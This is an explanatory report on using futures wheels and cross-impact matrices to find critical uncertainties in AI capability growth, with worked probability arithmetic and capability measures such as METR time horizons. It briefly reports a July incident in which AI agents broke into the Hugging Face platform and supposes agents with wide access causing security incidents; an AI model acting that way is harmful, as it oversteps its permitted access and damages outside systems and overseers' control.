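# Foresight methods for identifying critical uncertainties in AI capability development

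## What a critical uncertainty is and how foresight methods look for one

Foresight is the use of structured methods to explore how the future may differ from the present. Governments and companies use it when they have to plan further ahead than they can confidently predict. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a handbook from the UK's Government Office for Science, describes twelve such methods, including rounds of expert questionnaires and workshops in which participants write stories about several possible futures.

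The growth of AI capabilities, meaning the range and difficulty of the tasks that AI systems can do, depends on many things, including how much companies spend, how many chips they can buy, whether researchers find better ways to train models, and what governments allow. A forecaster cannot study all of these in equal depth, so it helps to know which few unknowns make most of the difference. Foresight practitioners call these critical uncertainties. Two families of methods are meant to find them. In consequence mapping, a group starts from one development and traces what would follow from it. In cross-impact analysis, experts estimate how each development on a list would change the probability of every other.

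### Drivers, events and trends

A driver is a factor that affects how fast AI capabilities grow, such as investment or training compute, the amount of calculation used to produce a model. *A Cross-Impact Gaming Approach to Global Modeling* (Helmer, 1977) divides the developments a study may include into events, which are abrupt, like a technological breakthrough or a new law, and trends, which are gradual, like population growth.

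A single probability can describe a forecaster's uncertainty about whether an event will happen by a given date, but not about what level a trend will reach. For trends, Helmer uses what he calls a surprise threshold. If a forecaster expects AI companies to spend $800 billion on data centres in some future year, and gives even odds that the true figure will fall within $100 billion of that, the threshold is $100 billion and any figure further away counts as a surprise.

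An analyst can always turn a trend into an event by choosing a level and a date, such as "spending exceeds $900 billion in that year". This makes the arithmetic easier but loses information, because $899 billion and $300 billion now count as the same answer.

### Initial, conditional and joint probability

Suppose a forecaster is considering two events that could happen by the end of 2028. In event A, the largest AI companies double their yearly spending on data centres. In event B, a company trains a model with ten times the compute of any earlier model. The forecaster first gives each event an initial probability, before working out how the events interact, such as 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B (all numbers here are illustrative). The forecaster then assumes that A has happened and estimates the probability of B again. With twice the money available, such a large training run seems more likely,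 perhaps 0.6. This is the conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A).

The joint probability, the probability that both events happen, is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Multiplying the two initial probabilities would have given 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is correct only if the events are independent, meaning that learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other.

The same three numbers give the remaining quantities. Out of 100 possible futures, both events happen in 30 and B happens in 40, so B happens without A in 10. A doesn't happen in 50, so the probability of B if A doesn't happen is 10/50, or 0.2. P(A|B) is 30/40, or 0.75. It is easy to confuse with P(B|A), which is 0.15 lower here.

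The phrase "initial probability" can refer to either of two estimates, which Gordon (1994) describes in *Cross-Impact Method*. In some studies, experts judge the probability of each event on the assumption that none of the others has happened. In others, they take the whole set of possible events into account, an approach Gordon considers more elegant. A forecaster with the beliefs above would report 0.2 for event B under the first practice and 0.4 under the second, so anyone comparing two sets of forecasts has to know which practice each panel followed.

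A conditional probability also doesn't show why two events go together. Spending may pay for the training run, or a common cause, such as cheap credit, may bring on both. Helmer insists that the entries in a cross-impact table should record causal effects, not correlations. The distinction matters to a government that wants fewer giant training runs, because curbing spending would reduce them if spending were the cause but not if cheap credit explained the whole connection.

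### What makes an uncertainty critical

The term "critical uncertainty" comes from scenario planning, the practice of writing several contrasting accounts of the future and testing plans against each. *A scenario-based approach to strategic planning* (Wulf, Brands and Meissner, 2011) describes a typical procedure. Participants score every factor from one to ten for potential impact and for uncertainty, and analysts plot the scores on a grid. They drop factors with low impact, however uncertain those factors are. Factors with high impact and low to medium uncertainty are "trends", a narrower use of the word than Helmer's. The paper's example is the ageing of Germany's population, which will change how companies operate and whose direction hardly anyone doubts. Factors that score high on both are the critical uncertainties. In a study of European airlines, the procedure identified six, including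 economic growth, geopolitical stability and the spread of low-cost carriers to new routes.

British officials use nearly the same chart. GO-Science's *Driver Mapping* worksheet has importance to the policy area on one axis and certainty of the outcome on the other.

Planners can sort thirty factors in an afternoon with a grid like this, but it doesn't show whether a driver that scores nine for impact and three for uncertainty should rank above one that scores six and seven. Many scenario planners would not have wanted a numerical answer. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, recalls that the first generation of them, at the oil company Shell, the research institute SRI International and the consultancy GBN, insisted that nobody should ever attach probabilities to scenarios. He adds that very few scenario analysts have used cross-impact analysis. But for a forecaster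 who is willing to state probabilities, probability theory provides a way to weigh impact against uncertainty.

### The same idea as a formula

Suppose the yes/no outcome is that, by the end of 2028, some AI system can complete software projects that take a skilled engineer a month, with a 50% success rate. A driver happens with probability p. The outcome has probability q1 if the driver happens and q0 if it does not. The driver's influence is the gap q1 − q0.

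A forecaster who does not know what the driver will do should give the outcome the probability

q = p·q1 + (1 − p)·q0.

A forecaster who learned the driver's fate in advance would move from q to q1 or to q0. A little algebra gives the size of each move:

q1 − q = (1 − p)(q1 − q0)

q0 − q = −p(q1 − q0)

Squaring the two moves, and weighting each by the probability that it occurs, gives

p(1 − p)²(q1 − q0)² + (1 − p)p²(q1 − q0)² = p(1 − p)(q1 − q0)².

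The right-hand side is the part of the outcome's variance that the driver accounts for. Variance here is the expected squared difference between the forecast and what happens, counting a "yes" as 1 and a "no" as 0. The total variance of a yes/no outcome is q(1 − q), which never exceeds 0.25. A critical uncertainty is a driver whose p(1 − p)(q1 − q0)² is large compared with that of the other drivers. The factor p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the driver is. It peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when the driver is certain either way.

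Two hypothetical drivers show how impact and uncertainty can trade off. A forecaster is almost certain that AI companies can keep buying more chips every year, and the outcome depends heavily on whether they can. The forecaster has no idea whether researchers will find a far more efficient way to train models, but that would affect the outcome less.

| Driver | p | q1 | q0 | Gap | Variance accounted for |
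|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply keeps growing | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.6² = 0.017 |
| More efficient training method | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.0225 |

The training method has half the influence of chip supply but still ranks higher. Both rows imply the same overall probability for the outcome, 0.65, and so the same total variance of 0.2275. The training method accounts for about 10% of that variance and chip supply for about 7.5%. A forecaster who answers 0.65 can expect a squared error of 0.2275. Advance news about the training method would cut the expected error to 0.205, and advance news about chip supply would cut it to about 0.210, so most of the error would remain in either case.

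The ranking is also sensitive to small changes in the estimates. If the forecaster lowers the probability of growing chip supply from 0.95 to 0.93, the driver's variance rises from 0.017 to 0.023 and it overtakes the training method. An expert panel is unlikely to reliably tell a 5% chance of failure from a 7% chance. The problem nearly disappears in the middle of the scale, where p(1 − p) only falls from 0.25 to 0.21 as p moves from 0.5 to 0.3. Errors about influence have a large effect at any probability, because the formula squares the gap. An expert who overstates a driver's influence by half inflates its variance by a factor of 2.25.

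A driver with a low figure can still deserve preparation, because the formula ranks drivers only by how much a forecaster would gain from knowing them. If chip supply did fail, a one-in-twenty chance, the probability of the outcome would fall from 0.68 to 0.08, and a government might well want a plan for that. The formula also treats drivers one at a time. When drivers move together, their separate figures overlap and cannot be added.

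### Where the two families come from

Cross-impact analysis began as a game called *Future*. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed it in 1966 from the idea that people's sense of how future events interact might serve as a basis for forecasting. Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company had many thousands of copies made as promotional gifts. The Computer History Museum's entry *Future, a game of strategy, influence and chance* lists sixty event cards and a twenty-sided die, and names Hans Goldschmidt as a third designer.

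According to Gordon, each card described one future event and gave its probability, which was largely his and Helmer's own judgement. Players rolled the die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how much it raised or lowered the probabilities of other events. They could also invest in an event they wanted, and sometimes the best strategy was to invest in a different event that would make the desired one more likely.

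In 1968 Gordon and his colleague Hayward programmed the approach at the University of California, Los Angeles. Their program took the events in random order, decided by chance whether each one happened, adjusted the probabilities of the others, and repeated the whole process many times. An event's new probability was the share of runs in which it happened. Each entry in the resulting table, the cross-impact matrix, is the answer to Gordon's question, "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?"

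Other researchers soon changed the method. In 1972 Norman Dalkey put conditional probabilities into the matrix, and Julius Kane published KSIM, a version that used trends instead of events. Helmer's *Cross-Impact Gaming Applied to Global Resources* (1978) combined both in one model, with nine events, such as the first large fusion power plant, and eleven trends, such as food supply per person.

The best-known form of consequence mapping is the futures wheel, which Jerome Glenn invented in 1971 as a student at the Antioch Graduate School of Education and which first appeared in print in the spring of 1972. In *The Futures Wheel*, Glenn (2021) describes how a group writes a development in the middle of a sheet of paper, puts its direct consequences in a ring around it, and puts the consequences of those in a further ring, asking at every step what happens next. Bengston (2015), writing for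 managers of natural resources, explains that the outer rings are useful because people can usually see the direct effects of a change, while the second- and third-order effects are less obvious and may matter most.

A futures wheel contains no probabilities. Glenn counts this as a weakness, along with the method's vagueness about timing and the risk that a group mistakes correlations for causes. His original instructions were more cautious about causation. He had participants name what necessarily goes with a development, and people began to speak of "impacts" and "consequences" as the method came into common use.

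A wheel cannot identify a critical uncertainty by itself, because the formula needs p, q1 and q0, and the wheel provides none of them. It can provide candidates, and Glenn suggests drawing a wheel for each event before starting a cross-impact analysis. A cross-impact matrix has the necessary numbers if the analyst includes the outcome as one of the events. The probability of the outcome given the driver is q1, and q0 can be calculated from it in the same way as the 0.2 in the data-centre example.

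### Why not extend the curve

A simpler way to forecast is to plot past progress and extend the line. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) calls this method, trend extrapolation, the most common statistical forecasting technique and cites a famous success. In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the trend, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997.

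Russell and Norvig did not need to know how much of the improvement came from faster computers and how much from better programs, because the combined effect stayed regular. But this approach gives no warning when one of the contributors is about to stall. GO-Science observes that models that project the past forward depend on the system as a whole continuing to work in the same way, and they become less reliable over longer periods as the world changes. Helmer made a related complaint in 1978 about models that link trends only to other trends, which could account for a sudden shock only if someone switched them to a different set of parameters. AI adds a difficulty that chess did not have. Broad targets such as human-level machine intelligence had no accepted measure when Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote in 2020, so there was no trend to extend.

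Both families of foresight methods are more complex than a single curve, but they produce a list of named drivers that a government can watch or try to influence. For AI, the added complexity is worthwhile only if the methods can find the drivers that matter. They rely on expert judgement, and Gordon concedes that nobody has proved that people judge conditional probabilities better than unconditional ones.

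Which driver ranks as most critical also depends on whether the drivers are treated as independent. Gordon remarks that a cross-impact analysis is simpler if the events on the list are independent of one another, but the method's purpose is to study interactions. A forecaster who projects investment, computing power and research progress as three separate trends makes the same simplification. If the three actually rise and fall together, treating them as independent may blur the forecast and may also put the wrong driver at the top of the list.

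## Defining the outcome and finding candidate drivers with a futures wheel

A driver's influence on AI capabilities, q1 − q0, depends on which outcome the forecaster chooses. A study therefore has to begin by choosing a measure of capability, a level on that measure, and a forecast date by which the event must have happened to count. AI forecasters mostly choose between single benchmarks, indexes that combine many benchmarks, and METR's time horizon, and some of these stay useful much longer than others.

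### Three measures and how long they last

In July 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI launched the benchmark FrontierMath Tier 4, a fixed set of very hard mathematics problems. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). About 14 months after the launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98% and called the test saturated. If a foresight study in mid-2025 had looked for drivers that would push the score past 50% by the end of 2028, that outcome would have arrived two years early. The two percentages also come from slightly different tests, because Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026.

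The Epoch Capabilities Index lasts longer because it combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale and can add harder tests as models master the old ones. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, using an internal version of the index, finds a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as the Russian outlet iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Over two years, the difference between the two rates adds up to about five points, or roughly four months of progress.

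The rate at which an index rises can also change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data at the AI company Anthropic. It found that Anthropic's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow.

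A more basic drawback is that readers can't picture what a point on an index represents. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

METR's time horizon has a meaning outside the test. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, estimated OpenAI's o3 to have a 50% time horizon of around 110 minutes, and found that the 50% time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

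METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the time horizon is calculated. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the work and uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that let it act over many steps, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's probability of success to task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which that probability is 50%.

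To locate that crossing, METR needs long tasks that the model often fails. When a model completes nearly every task in the set, the crossing falls at lengths where METR has hardly any tasks, so its position is hard to determine. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, an earlier forum post, counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's result significantly.

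The results also depend on which tasks are used. On the original set, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set and put GPT-5 at 3 hours and 34 minutes, over 50% longer, although METR says the new values generally fall within the old margins of error. A forecaster who cares about reliability might prefer the 80% time horizon, but it adds less information than it seems to. In a separate note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) explains that its curve has only two parameters, so a model that improves at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% figure.

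METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presented new evaluations on 20 November 2026. It adds tasks that take people far longer, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information as reporting that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that the longer tasks have extended the range the measure can cover.

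The models did much worse on open-ended work. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark time horizons far exceed what AI can do on real research work, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's internal figures fit the first part of his claim. Its agents complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They therefore probably succeed half the time on tasks of two or three hours, compared with about forty hours on METR's tasks. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they hand over as the models improved. Still, performance on METR's tasks and performance on work inside a laboratory are different outcomes, and forecasts of them may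 have different critical uncertainties.

### Choosing the level and the date

A time horizon seems the best of the three for a study that has to stay open for two or three years, provided the forecaster sets the level high enough. Suppose the outcome is a 50% time horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, by the end of 2028. If the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, models would reach that level around July 2027. A forecaster who trusts that trend might give the outcome a probability of 0.95. All the drivers together would then have a variance of only 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 to account for, about a fifth of the 0.25 that an even bet would leave.

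If the same arithmetic is extended to the end of 2028, the time horizon reaches about 2.7 working years with a doubling time of 3.6 months, 1.6 working years with four months, and only about three months with the original seven. Whether models reach one working year by then is much less certain, and depends on the drivers that could speed up or slow down the trend.

A level that high is hard to measure, because somebody has to build year-long tasks and estimate how long a person would need for them. If nobody does, nobody can judge the outcome. A careful definition therefore includes a fallback, such as a stated level on the Epoch index or the verdict of a named panel.

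### Turning a vague driver into an event

Drivers need to be defined as precisely as the outcome. For example, to agree whether "AI systems carry out most of a leading laboratory's research engineering" has happened, two people would have to settle which laboratories count as leading, what share counts as most, and whether an agent has carried out a task if an engineer had to intervene twice.

OpenAI's 46% is the success rate on tasks that staff gave to agents, not the share of all work that agents did, so it doesn't answer the middle question. If staff hand over half of their work and the agents complete 90% of it, the agents have done 45% of the total, which is less than half.

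An outcome defined so that two people could judge it the same way might read: "By 31 December 2027, AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind complete more than half of the laboratory's research engineering without human intervention, measured by the hours the work would have taken a person." The definition also needs a rule for what counts as evidence. If the event counts only when a company publishes the figure, a "no" may mean only that no company published it, and the forecaster would be predicting disclosure instead of automation. A panel with access to surveys and interviews as well as company figures would take longer to reach a judgment but would assess the automation more directly.

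The event must also be distinct from the outcome. If the outcome is a time horizon of one month, the event "Agents reliably complete month-long software tasks" would appear to have an enormous influence on it, because the two statements mean nearly the same thing. Such an event would top any ranking without helping the forecaster understand why capabilities grow.

### Drawing the wheel

After defining the event, a group can draw a futures wheel to collect candidate drivers. Practice varies, so the steps below draw on two sources: the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) guide *Introduction to the Futures Wheel* and the instructions given to workshop groups in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026). This report adds the fourth and fifth steps for groups that want to find drivers.

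1. Write the event in the middle of a sheet and assume that it has happened.
2. Ask what happens next as a direct result, and write the answers in a ring around the centre. In the workshops an answer went on the sheet only if everyone in the group found it plausible.
3. Take each entry in turn, assume that it has happened as well, and ask again. Stop after the third ring. UNDP suggests at least one good and one bad consequence at every layer.
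4. Draw a line between two branches wherever an entry on one would make an entry on the other more or less likely, and mark the direction.
5. Score each entry for likelihood and importance.
6. Group similar entries, working mainly from the outer two rings.

UNDP warns against verbs such as "affects" and "impacts", because a vague entry in the first ring leads to vaguer ones further out. For example, a group can derive more specific consequences from "the laboratory stops hiring junior engineers" than from "automation affects hiring".

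Scoring chains of consequences is about as old as the futures wheel itself. Jones (1972), in *Generating Social Impact Scenarios*, traced the effects of raising the retirement age for American civil servants from 70 to 75. He gave every link a probability, a direction, a strength (strong, moderate or weak), and the number of months before the effect would arrive. He thought this let a critic dispute one entry without rejecting the whole diagram. The futurist Joel Barker later built scoring into a variant called the Implications Wheel, in which participants rate each consequence for likelihood and desirability.

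In a search for drivers, desirability matters less than importance, which is how much a consequence would speed up or slow down the growth of AI capabilities. The group should keep the likelihood and importance scores separate, because multiplying them, as people often do with lists of risks, favors consequences that are almost certain. A consequence with a likelihood of 0.95 and an importance of 3 out of 5 would score 2.85, while one with a likelihood of 0.5 and an importance of 5 would score only 2.5, even though a forecaster would rather know whether the second one will happen.

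A group can also use the futures wheel in reverse, by putting the event in the middle and asking what would have to happen first. This is a more direct way to find drivers, because the ordinary wheel collects effects, and an effect of automation drives AI progress only if it in turn changes the pace of that progress.

### A worked wheel

The table shows part of a wheel around the event "AI systems carry out most of a leading laboratory's research engineering". Each row is a branch. The probabilities are illustrative, and each is conditional on the central event and every event to its left in the row.

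| First ring | Second ring | Third ring |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers start far more experiments (0.9) | Experiments wait in a queue for chips (0.7) | The laboratory takes chips away from paying customers (0.5) |
| Running the agents costs more than the researchers' salaries (0.8) | The laboratory needs new investment to keep them running (0.5) | Investors demand that more agents go to paying work (0.4) |
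| Staff spend most of their week choosing and checking work (0.8) | Research speeds up mainly where a program can check the result (0.7) | The laboratory puts more effort into building automatic checks (0.7) |
| Agents get wide access to the laboratory's systems (0.9) | An agent causes a serious security incident (0.4) | The laboratory or a government halts the agents' research work for a month (0.3) |

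Several of the entries have some support from late 2026. iXBT reports that the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth about $2,400 a day at the company's list prices in October, up from $1,500 in September. Over 250 working days, the October figure comes to $600,000. OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than the agents at picking promising directions, which fits the third branch. Newsroom America's observation that training has brought the largest gains where a computer can check the answer also fits that branch. For the fourth branch, the recorded working week of OpenAI's safety and alignment staff grew by 77% between January and September. The company links this partly to a July incident in which AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

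Two lines between branches matter here. Agents run on chips, so using them more lengthens the queue for experiments, while halting their work would shorten it.

Multiplying along the first row gives the queue for chips a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Like every number on the wheel, this assumes that the centre event has happened, whereas a cross-impact matrix needs an initial probability that doesn't assume it. Suppose the forecaster gives the centre event a probability of 0.4, and thinks that a queue would form with a probability of 0.3 without it. The initial probability of a queue is then 0.4 × 0.63 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.43, so using 0.63 in the matrix would overstate it by almost half.

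The reversed wheel adds other candidates. Before agents could do most of the engineering, they would have to improve at the tasks where they are now weak. They succeed in 79% of cases when OpenAI's staff ask them to monitor a training run, but in only 25% when asked to write code for running and serving models, and in 29% when asked to build the environments in which models are trained and tested. The laboratory would also need enough chips to run the agents, which already work a total of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, up from 0.5. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. This suggests that computing power is scarce.

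From the two wheels together a group might take the following list.

| Candidate driver | Event, with a forecast date of 31 December 2027 |
|---|---|
| Chips available for research | OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind confirms that it rationed its researchers' use of agents for lack of chips |
| Investment | The market value of OpenAI or Anthropic falls to half of its earlier peak |
| Research judgement of AI systems | METR's staff find at least one in ten AI-designed evaluations useful |
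| Automatic checking of results | OpenAI reports that agents succeed in at least 70% of tasks that involve building training and test environments |
| Halts after incidents | A government or a leading laboratory stops research agents for at least 30 days in a row |

These events are narrower than the drivers they stand for. A fall in market value is only one way for investment to dry up, and a company might lose half its value and keep spending. The group accepts this narrowness so that someone outside the group can later tell which events happened.

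### Loops, long chains and familiar ideas

A futures wheel shows effects running only outwards from the centre, but real causes can form loops. If automated engineering leads to more experiments, the experiments may lead to better models, which can take over still more of the engineering. The wheel would place "better models" in an outer ring, with no link back to automated engineering. The group also starts by assuming that the central event has happened, which fixes its probability at 1, so nothing further out can raise or lower it. Jones admitted that influence ran only one way in his own diagram too, where economic changes affected where people lived but never the other way round.

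An outer entry that would make the centre more or less likely indicates a hidden loop. The worked wheel has at least two such entries. A month-long halt would undo the central event, and more automatic checks would make it easier to train better agents. A group can find these entries by checking, once the wheel is finished, whether each item in the outer ring would change the centre. It can then draw an arrow back to the centre, but it needs another method to work out the consequences.

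Long chains of events are less likely than they seem. If a story has four steps, each with a probability of 0.8, the probability that all four happen is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41. This holds only if each 0.8 is conditional on all the earlier steps. If the group scored each event on its own, the probability that all four happen could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Out of 100 possible futures, each event fails in 20. If the failures never coincide, 80 futures contain a failure and all four events happen in the remaining 20. If the failures always coincide, they affect the same 20 futures, and all four events happen in the other 80.

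The usual prompt, "if this occurs, what happens next?", encourages participants to assume only the previous step, which isn't enough either. For example, a queue for chips is unlikely if a laboratory runs far more experiments because it has bought a great many chips, but quite likely if it runs more because agents have made experiments easy to start. A participant who thinks only about "far more experiments" will blend the two cases and give an estimate that fits neither.

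A low probability for a chain can also mislead, by making its last event seem less likely than it is. Jones listed what he called a partial series of historical events that followed the invention of man-made fabrics. It begins with falling use of cotton, continues with the loss of farm work for Black labourers in the South and their migration north, and ends at the ninth step with the election of Black officials in northern cities. Someone who had written down that chain in advance, giving each step a probability of 0.8, would have given the whole chain 13%. But the last event could also have come about by other routes, so its own probability must be at least 13% and may be far higher. Jones made a similar point about his retirement example, where payments from the pension fund would also depend on prices and on how many people reached 65.

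An entry that appears on many branches is harder to interpret. UNDP says repetition may indicate a systemic challenge that deserves extra attention. It could just as well mean that the group thinks of the subject first because they know it well. People who work in AI often talk about chips, for example, and may name a chip shortage as a cause on most branches. In Govers and colleagues' workshops, a participant who worked in policy proposed that chatbots go through approvals like those of the US drug regulator, and the AI tool's suggestions tended towards legal risks and risks from the model's own capabilities.

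One test is to write out the mechanism each time an entry appears. In the worked wheel, chips come up in the queue for experiments, in the cost of running agents and in the reversed wheel, but always because agents and experiments need computing power. The group therefore has one reason to take chips seriously, rather than three. Another test is to have a second group with a different background draw its own wheel without seeing the first. An entry that both groups reach by separate mechanisms is a stronger candidate for the list.

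### Does a wheel find more than a brainstorm?

Govers and colleagues provide a rare comparison, although they set out to study how AI might help teams brainstorm the effects of an AI product. They considered thirty structured methods and chose the futures wheel and empathy mapping, in which a group imagines what a particular user sees, thinks and feels. They rejected cross-impact analysis because they considered it suited to narrower problems. They used five workshops with 28 people to help design an AI assistant based on GPT-4.1, then tested it in ten more workshops with 54 people.

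Six of those ten groups discussed a chatbot companion. Two used a wheel, two used empathy mapping and two brainstormed on a blank canvas. In each pair, only one group had the assistant. The other four groups discussed an AI system for allocating donated kidneys, using a wheel or empathy mapping, again with and without the assistant. Five raters from a pool of 90 people who worked in law or AI engineering scored every idea.

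The paper reports that structured methods clearly outperform free brainstorming, but its appendix only partly supports this for the futures wheel. These are the figures for the chatbot's risks.

| Source of the idea | Number of risks | Plausibility (1–5) | Novelty (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free brainstorming | 67 | 3.72 | 1.79 |
| Wheel, first ring | 33 | 3.69 | 1.83 |
| Wheel, second ring | 50 | 3.55 | 1.71 |
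| Wheel, third ring | 28 | 3.32 | 1.80 |
| Empathy mapping | 78 | 4.03 | 1.90 |

The wheel produced 111 risks, two-thirds more than free brainstorming did. They were no more novel than the brainstormed risks, and they became less plausible with every ring. Plausibility also fell in the kidney groups, from 3.79 in the first ring to 2.72 in the third, though the third ring held only six risks. Some decline is to be expected, because raters judged whether each risk could arise from the product itself, and a third-ring risk needs two other things to happen first. In the chatbot groups, however, ideas for preventing harm became more plausible toward the outer rings.

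Each condition had only one group, so a few talkative or well-informed people could account for much of the difference between methods. The raters scored how plausible the ideas seemed, and nobody has checked the ideas against what later happened. The groups were listing the effects of a product, which is easier than finding what drives a whole field. The results give some reason to expect a longer list from a wheel and to distrust its outer ring, but little reason to expect better ideas.

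AI help made a larger difference, at least on the familiar subject. Among groups working on chatbots, those with the assistant produced 48% more ideas than those without, and the ideas scored higher on most measures of quality but not on uniqueness or novelty. For the kidney system, only two measures of quality improved. The paper reports a 22% increase in ideas there, but the counts in its results, 138 against 98, give an increase of 41%. Less than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the assistant. The assistant used GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, and a current model might provide much more knowledge about kidneys.

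How the groups used the assistant may be a better guide than the scores. They disliked an early version that offered ideas unasked, and preferred to develop their own first and turn to the AI when stuck. They readily let it sort the notes into clusters. One participant in a wheel group noticed that when time ran short, people became "less critical of what the tool said". A group looking for drivers of AI progress would do well to fill in at least the first ring itself and leave enough time to question what the assistant adds.

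## Building a cross-impact matrix and ranking the drivers

The two wheels gave five candidate drivers. With the outcome added, the list has six events, which become the rows and columns of a cross-impact matrix. Gordon's procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the events.
2. Give each event an initial probability.
3. For every ordered pair, ask for the new probability of one event if the other occurs.
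4. Check that the answers are compatible.
5. Simulate the events many times, then change some of the inputs and simulate again.

### How many questions the panel has to answer

A matrix of n events requires n² − n judgements, because no event is scored against itself. Six events need 30 judgements, nine need 72 and 25 need 600. At two minutes each, 600 judgements would take 20 hours. Gordon writes that most studies include between 10 and 40 events. Forty events need 1,560 judgements, and he warns that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high".

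Some versions also require the probability of each event if another does not occur. Swain, Halverson and colleagues (1991), in *Markov Formulation of Cross-Impact Analysis for Impact Assessment and Forecasting*, count 2n² − n estimates in that case, including the initial probabilities, or 153 for nine events. They illustrate the method with three AI capabilities from AIM-TECH, a 1985 study in which experts estimated when AI would reach the capabilities that three Air Force aims depended on. Their illustrative probabilities for 2002 are 85% for reasoning by analogy, 65% for common sense and 37% for planning against an adversary. Even with only three capabilities, the method needs 15 estimates.

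A shorter list means less work, but the results can't show the influence of anything left off it, such as electricity in a study of AI. Gordon advises starting from the literature and interviews with experts, then merging closely related events. For example, "OpenAI rations its researchers' chips" and "Anthropic rations its researchers' chips" could become one event, which would save 18 questions in a list of ten.

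### The range an answer can fall in

Suppose a panel estimates that, by the end of 2028, the probability of a training run ten times larger than any before it is 0.5 and the probability of automated AI research is 0.3. The panel also estimates that the probability of automated research would be 0.7 if the training run happened.

That answer is impossible. If the training run happens in 50 of 100 possible futures, a conditional probability of 70% means that automated research happens in 35 of those 50. But the panel has already said that automated research happens in only 30 of the 100. Even if the training run happened in all 30, the conditional probability would be 30/50, or 0.6.

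The general limits come from splitting the probability of an event A into the futures where B happens and the futures where it doesn't:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A|B) + P(not B) × P(A|not B)

The last term contains a probability the panel hasn't stated, but it must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives the highest possible value of P(A|B), and setting it to 1 gives the lowest:

(P(A) + P(B) − 1) / P(B) ≤ P(A|B) ≤ P(A) / P(B)

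If the left side is negative, the lower limit is 0, and if the right side exceeds 1, the upper limit is 1. Gordon's printed formula for the lower limit has its inequality sign the wrong way round. In Gordon's example, event n has a probability of 0.50 and event m has a probability of 0.60. Out of 100 futures, n occurs in 50 and m in 60, so both occur in at least 10 and at most 50. The probability of n given m is therefore between 10/60, or 0.17, and 50/60, or 0.83.

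The panel can either lower the conditional probability to 0.6 or less, or raise the initial probability of automated research to at least 0.35. Panula-Ontto (2016), in *AXIOM Method for Cross-Impact Modeling and Analysis*, leaves the choice to the experts. The smallest change of either kind implies that automated research never happens without the giant training run. A panel that doesn't believe this needs a larger change. If it gives automated research a 10% chance without the run, it can keep the conditional probability at 0.7 and raise the initial probability to 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40, or keep the initial probability at 0.3 and lower the conditional probability to 0.5.

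Some programs correct faulty answers automatically. Schindler (1979), in *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*, describes a rule by the futures researcher Selwyn Enzer, who assumed that experts had the direction of an effect right and only its size wrong. His program moved a faulty answer to the nearest permitted value, here 0.6. The program in Mphahlele, Olugbara and colleagues (2011), *Cross-impact analysis experimentation using two techniques to revise marginal probabilities*, uses the middle of the permitted range instead. Here the range is 0 to 0.6, so the program would enter 0.3. Because that is also the initial probability of automated research, the program would record no effect from the training run, even though the experts said it would more than double the chance of automation.

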